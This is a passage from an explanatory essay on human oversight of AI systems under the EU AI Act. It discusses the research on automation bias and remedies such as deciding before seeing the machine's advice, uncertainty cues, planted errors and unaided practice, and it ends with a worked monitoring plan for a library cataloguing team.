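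These duties strengthen the Polish adviser's defence. They fall on her employer, and a manager who forbids changes is withholding the authority that Article 26 requires. But the article does not mention time, although "support" might include it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

The duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without this amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, the first of them would have applied from 2 August 2026. The dates are now:

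| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if unchanged |

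A bank could therefore go on using an unchanged credit-scoring system from 2026 indefinitely without these duties ever applying to it.

Software that files invoices or suggests catalogue headings would normally fall outside the high-risk categories. The Act's general rule on AI literacy does cover it, but the amendment weakened that rule. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development.

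### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies do not prevent the harm they are meant to prevent. He also argued that the appearance of human control makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results.

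Article 14 is open to the first criticism. It asks providers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may change very little. In the flight experiments, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction did not reduce errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. A regulator would also find it difficult to prove a breach. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when a supervisor has recognised automation bias.

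The Act does not rely on supervisors alone. It also sets requirements on matters such as data and accuracy. Under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. In practice, though, a company may test its system less thoroughly because it expects people to catch the errors, a danger that the EDPS also describes.

The EDPS replies with four conditions for effective oversight, adopted from work by Sterz and colleagues. Supervisors must have the means to intervene, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting decisions to be fair. The Polish advisers had formal power to intervene but lacked usable information and, in some offices, real freedom to use that power. The EDPS would therefore not count their approvals as effective oversight.

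Overseers' intentions depend heavily on their employer. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the recovery of supposed welfare overpayments, many employees processed debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

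The four conditions are more useful for identifying oversight that is bound to fail than oversight that will work. The students in the flight experiment came close to meeting all four but still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

Green and the EDPS agree more than it first appears. The EDPS warns that relying on people as the final safeguard can legitimise defective systems. It wants public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system, and a ban on systems that violate fundamental rights. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its supervisors can do what it expects of them.

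That demand for evidence is the most useful part of Green's proposal. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how many errors supervisors catch. Before relying on its advisers, the Polish employment service could have tested them on jobseekers it knew the algorithm had misclassified. If the advisers rarely corrected those cases in the time they normally had, the service would have known that their approval gave jobseekers little protection.

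## Ways to keep supervisors alert and skilled

If an employer tests its supervisors and finds that they miss too many errors, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to fix the problem. Researchers have proposed more specific remedies. Some make people check more or make checking easier, while others maintain the skill that checking requires.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A supervisor who sees the machine's answer first may never form her own opinion. The simplest remedy is to make her record an answer before she sees the machine's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls measures like this "cognitive forcing functions", meaning interruptions that make people think instead of taking a mental shortcut. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

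*To Trust or to Think* (2021) was an influential early test in which 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's advice with an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty. Others were given forcing functions, which made them answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. According to Romeo and Conti, the forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong advice, and when the advice was right, people did about equally well with either approach. But people liked the forcing functions less, and those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most, so forcing functions may help least with the supervisors who are most inclined to skip checks.

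Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Romeo and Conti describe a study of radiologists and cardiologists in which seeing the AI's answer first made wrong advice more influential but still improved accuracy overall. Doctors who answered first sometimes stuck to their own answer when the AI disagreed.

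Order also matters for summaries. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews affected people's opinions more when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had about the same effect in either position. An archivist who uses an AI summary to appraise a folder might therefore do better to open a few of the files before reading the summary.

The main drawback of having a supervisor decide every case before seeing the machine's advice is that she still does the whole job, so the machine saves her very little time. It makes more sense to require this for a random sample and for cases where a mistake would be serious. *From Tool to Teammate* describes one way to handle serious cases, which researchers tried with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. This could direct a supervisor's attention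 to the disputed points, although she would also have to check that the AI had described them fairly.

### Showing which answers are doubtful

Supervisors can't check everything thoroughly, so a signal showing which outputs are most likely to be wrong would help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, tested such a signal with 72 physicians trained in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

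One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registered plan, three AI models from different companies rated their confidence in each recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100 per cent confident, and orange otherwise.

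Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, but the physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The score also covers all six cases, so the gain doesn't measure how many more of the planted errors they caught.

The traffic light was a second opinion from other models, which may detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors they would make themselves. If all three models made the same mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a physician might be more likely to accept the diagnosis. A hospital should therefore test the light on errors the system makes naturally before relying on it.

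Alerts that tell supervisors to pay attention are easy to ignore. Before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, report that Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 to make the alerts more prominent and to suspend drivers from using Autopilot if they repeatedly failed to pay attention. They say it is not yet clear whether these changes worked.

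### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five maze experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. Similarly, a clerk can quickly check a claim about a 60-page contract if the software points to the clause it relied on, but a paragraph of plausible reasoning may only give her more to read.

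Romeo and Conti also describe an experiment in which radiologists saw heatmaps colouring the parts of a mammogram that had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

In a 2026 experiment, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit.

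However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers, which were right in 80 per cent of cases with the reasoning and 75 per cent without. If the radiologists had simply copied its answers, this improvement would account for five of the 7.2 points. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers would have to give both groups the same diagnoses.

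*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart showing how biased an AI system supposedly was against an ethnic group. Forty-eight people recruited online decided whether to grant prisoners parole, with AI recommendations that were right half of the time. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9 per cent of cases without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed about half of the time, so there was little automation bias for the chart to reduce. The chart also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

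The paper's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and white prisoners was 26.6 points without AI, 16.7 with AI and 11.1 with AI and the chart. But participants made eight decisions without AI, 16 with it and 32 with both, and gaps that arise by chance shrink as the number of decisions grows. People who were right 60 per cent of the time for both groups would still show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points by chance. These figures suggest that chance could explain most of the improvement, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers would not matter.

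### Planted errors and questions about reasons

An organization can plant known errors among real cases to measure how many of them a supervisor catches. This might also keep the supervisor alert, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Planting enough errors to have that effect takes a lot of work. If software gets 20 headings in 1,000 wrong, a library would have to add about 90 records with planted errors to raise the error rate to 10 per cent. Its cataloguers would spend 9 per cent more time checking, and someone would have to keep the planted errors out of the catalogue. A few planted errors are enough to measure performance, but probably too few to make people search harder, unless knowing about the test is enough to make them do so.

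Another approach is to question the supervisor's reasons for accepting an answer. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools. The first, a *reflection machine*, prompts users to think about their decision, perhaps by asking a radiologist which features of a nodule suggest that it is benign. The second presents *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion. It might tell a loan officer that the system's training data included few applicants with irregular incomes. Both are meant for people who defer to the automated system despite having evidence against its answer.

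The proposal is philosophical and does not include a trial. A specific reason for doubt seems more useful than a general question because it gives the supervisor information she may not have. If the same question appears with every case, she will probably learn to dismiss it, as people do with frequent false alarms.

### Training and accountability

Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors in the flight experiment where Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs with people working alone. This may be because a wrong instruction can remind people of the training, whereas nothing on the screen reminds them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

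Training people in the task itself may protect against automation bias better than a course about AI. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 210 nurses and physicians in which those with training in wound care were less likely to accept wrong AI advice about wounds. In another study, university students assessing loans relied less on wrong predictions when they also received information about lending. By contrast, in an experiment with 9,000 people, those with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make staff more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

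Holding people responsible is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more, but imposing accountability on some pilots had no significant effect. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling staff they are responsible won't make them check more.

A later experiment with 93 people choosing job candidates supports this. Romeo and Conti report that participants checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly when told that it could make errors, but not when responsibility was emphasised. Those who checked more thoroughly also made better decisions. A records-office clerk would probably benefit most from a specific warning, such as that the software often confuses contracts with contract amendments.

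### Practice without the machine

These remedies won't help much if the supervisor can no longer recognize a right answer. The obvious way to prevent skill decay is to have her do some cases with the machine switched off. For the same reason, pilots may not fly by instruments if they haven't done so for six months. Casner and colleagues advise practicing cognitive skills frequently, which suggests that a cataloguer would benefit more from an hour of unaided work every week than from a full day twice a year.

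Nobody yet knows how much practice is enough for office work. The studies of pilots, accountants and doctors did not compare different schedules, and the airline pilots who reported recent practice did not fly measurably better by hand. A large practice programme would be hard to justify on this evidence, but even a small one also shows the employer how well people perform unaided.

Practice on ordinary cases doesn't prepare people for unusual ones. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall despite an audible warning. Kahn and colleagues note concerns that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but they also blame the system's design, because a flurry of other alerts made it very hard to see what was happening. Practising normal flight might not have helped the crew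 with that problem.

Simulation lets people practise for rare failures without endangering anyone. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends exercises in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, along with an initial assessment without AI. The review does not test whether these proposals improve care. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limitations with an application that includes a chatbot. In an office, a simulation can be as simple as a folder of old cases with some wrong suggestions added.

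Regular tests of unaided performance can show an employer whether practice is working. They also guard against the problem Gan and Gan modelled, in which an organisation drops practice because its checker has become so good. Beginners have no skill to maintain, so they should do more of the work themselves, with hints instead of finished answers.

### How two armed services used similar machines

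Supervisors also learn from their employer how much to rely on a machine. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify and fire on threats without human input, although a person can stop them. The Army and Navy staffed the systems and trained their operators very differently.

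Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement. In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying an aircraft, and could do it manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty.

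During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people in coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents, the system was not in fully automatic mode, and a person had approved the attack on a misidentified target. Although the operators were formally in control, they had learned from their training and the system's earlier success to react quickly and trust it.

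The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, which used Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew would have done better to rely on the system, which had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing. Instead, while fighting Iranian ships, they reported a military aircraft descending.

The comparison shows that similar technology can leave people with very different roles, but it can't show which approach is safer. The systems were used against different threats in different wars, and there were too few disasters to compare. The 1991 manual also came out after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained. Scepticism about a machine can also be dangerous. Under the manual, sailors had to assume an aircraft was an enemy if it did not identify itself correctly and time was short.

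The lesson for an office is to look at what its rules and targets reward. If a library praises cataloguers for clearing 100 records a day and asks for a written reason whenever they reject a heading, it teaches them to accept headings, even if its policy requires careful review.

### A plan for a cataloguing team

Suppose that four cataloguers check 1,000 records a week to which software has assigned subject headings. Checking a record takes three minutes, or 50 hours a week for the team, while assigning headings from scratch takes 12 minutes. The team could add three tasks:

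| Weekly task | Records | Extra time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign headings before seeing the software's | 40, chosen at random | 6 hours | Practice; measuring the accuracy of the software and the cataloguers |
| Check records with planted errors | 8 | 25 minutes | Measuring the share of errors caught |
| Judge headings without knowing who or what chose them | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | Deciding which headings are acceptable |

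This adds almost ten hours a week, about a fifth of the time the team spends on checking. In the first task, each cataloguer saves her own headings for ten records, then sees the software's and may revise hers. The team can count how often she replaces a good heading with a bad one. A colleague then judges the headings that differ and some that match, since the cataloguer and the software can make the same mistake. The colleague also judges some headings that cataloguers changed during ordinary checking.

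The planted errors should include missing topics as well as obviously wrong headings. Everyone should know that the team plants errors, but not where.

Suppose that after ten weeks, the software was seriously wrong in 24 of the 400 sampled records (6 per cent), and the cataloguers caught 48 of the 80 planted errors (60 per cent). They also spoiled 1 per cent of the correct records. By the formula for the error rate after a review, their checking lowers it from 6 to about 3.3 per cent, so it is worth continuing. The team shouldn't use the planted errors to rank individuals, because a cataloguer who caught 12 of her 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 39 to 78 per cent.

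To check for lost skill, the team sets aside 60 old records with agreed headings and divides them into two sets, which four cataloguers work through without software. Two do the first set now and the second in six months, and the other two do them in the opposite order, so that a harder set would affect both rounds equally. Each round yields only 120 answers, so the test would reliably detect only a large decline. A cataloguer who does worse in the second round should get more practice and then a retest with plenty of time, in case she was hurrying.

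The team might be able to stop checking some kinds of record. It decides that it can accept serious errors in up to 2 per cent of records, a lower rate than its own checking leaves now. Textbooks make up 300 of each week's 1,000 records, and the software made no serious errors on the roughly 120 textbook records in the first sample. That isn't quite enough evidence, especially since the team picked out textbooks because their results looked good. It therefore draws half of its weekly sample from textbooks for the next 20 weeks, which gives it 400 new textbook records. If no more than three have serious errors, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2 per cent.

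It can then stop checking textbooks, apart from the 20 sampled each week, and save 14 hours a week. After a software update, it should check every textbook again until a new sample passes. It should also go back to checking them all if three or more of the 80 sampled in any four weeks have serious errors. That would happen in less than one in 100 such periods if the true error rate were still 0.5 per cent, but in about three in four if the rate had risen to 5 per cent.

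The other 700 records still need checking. More than 8 per cent of them will have errors because most of the easy records are gone, and errors should be easier to notice when they are more common. But a new cataloguer needs easy records to learn from, so she should start with the sampled textbooks and assign their headings herself.
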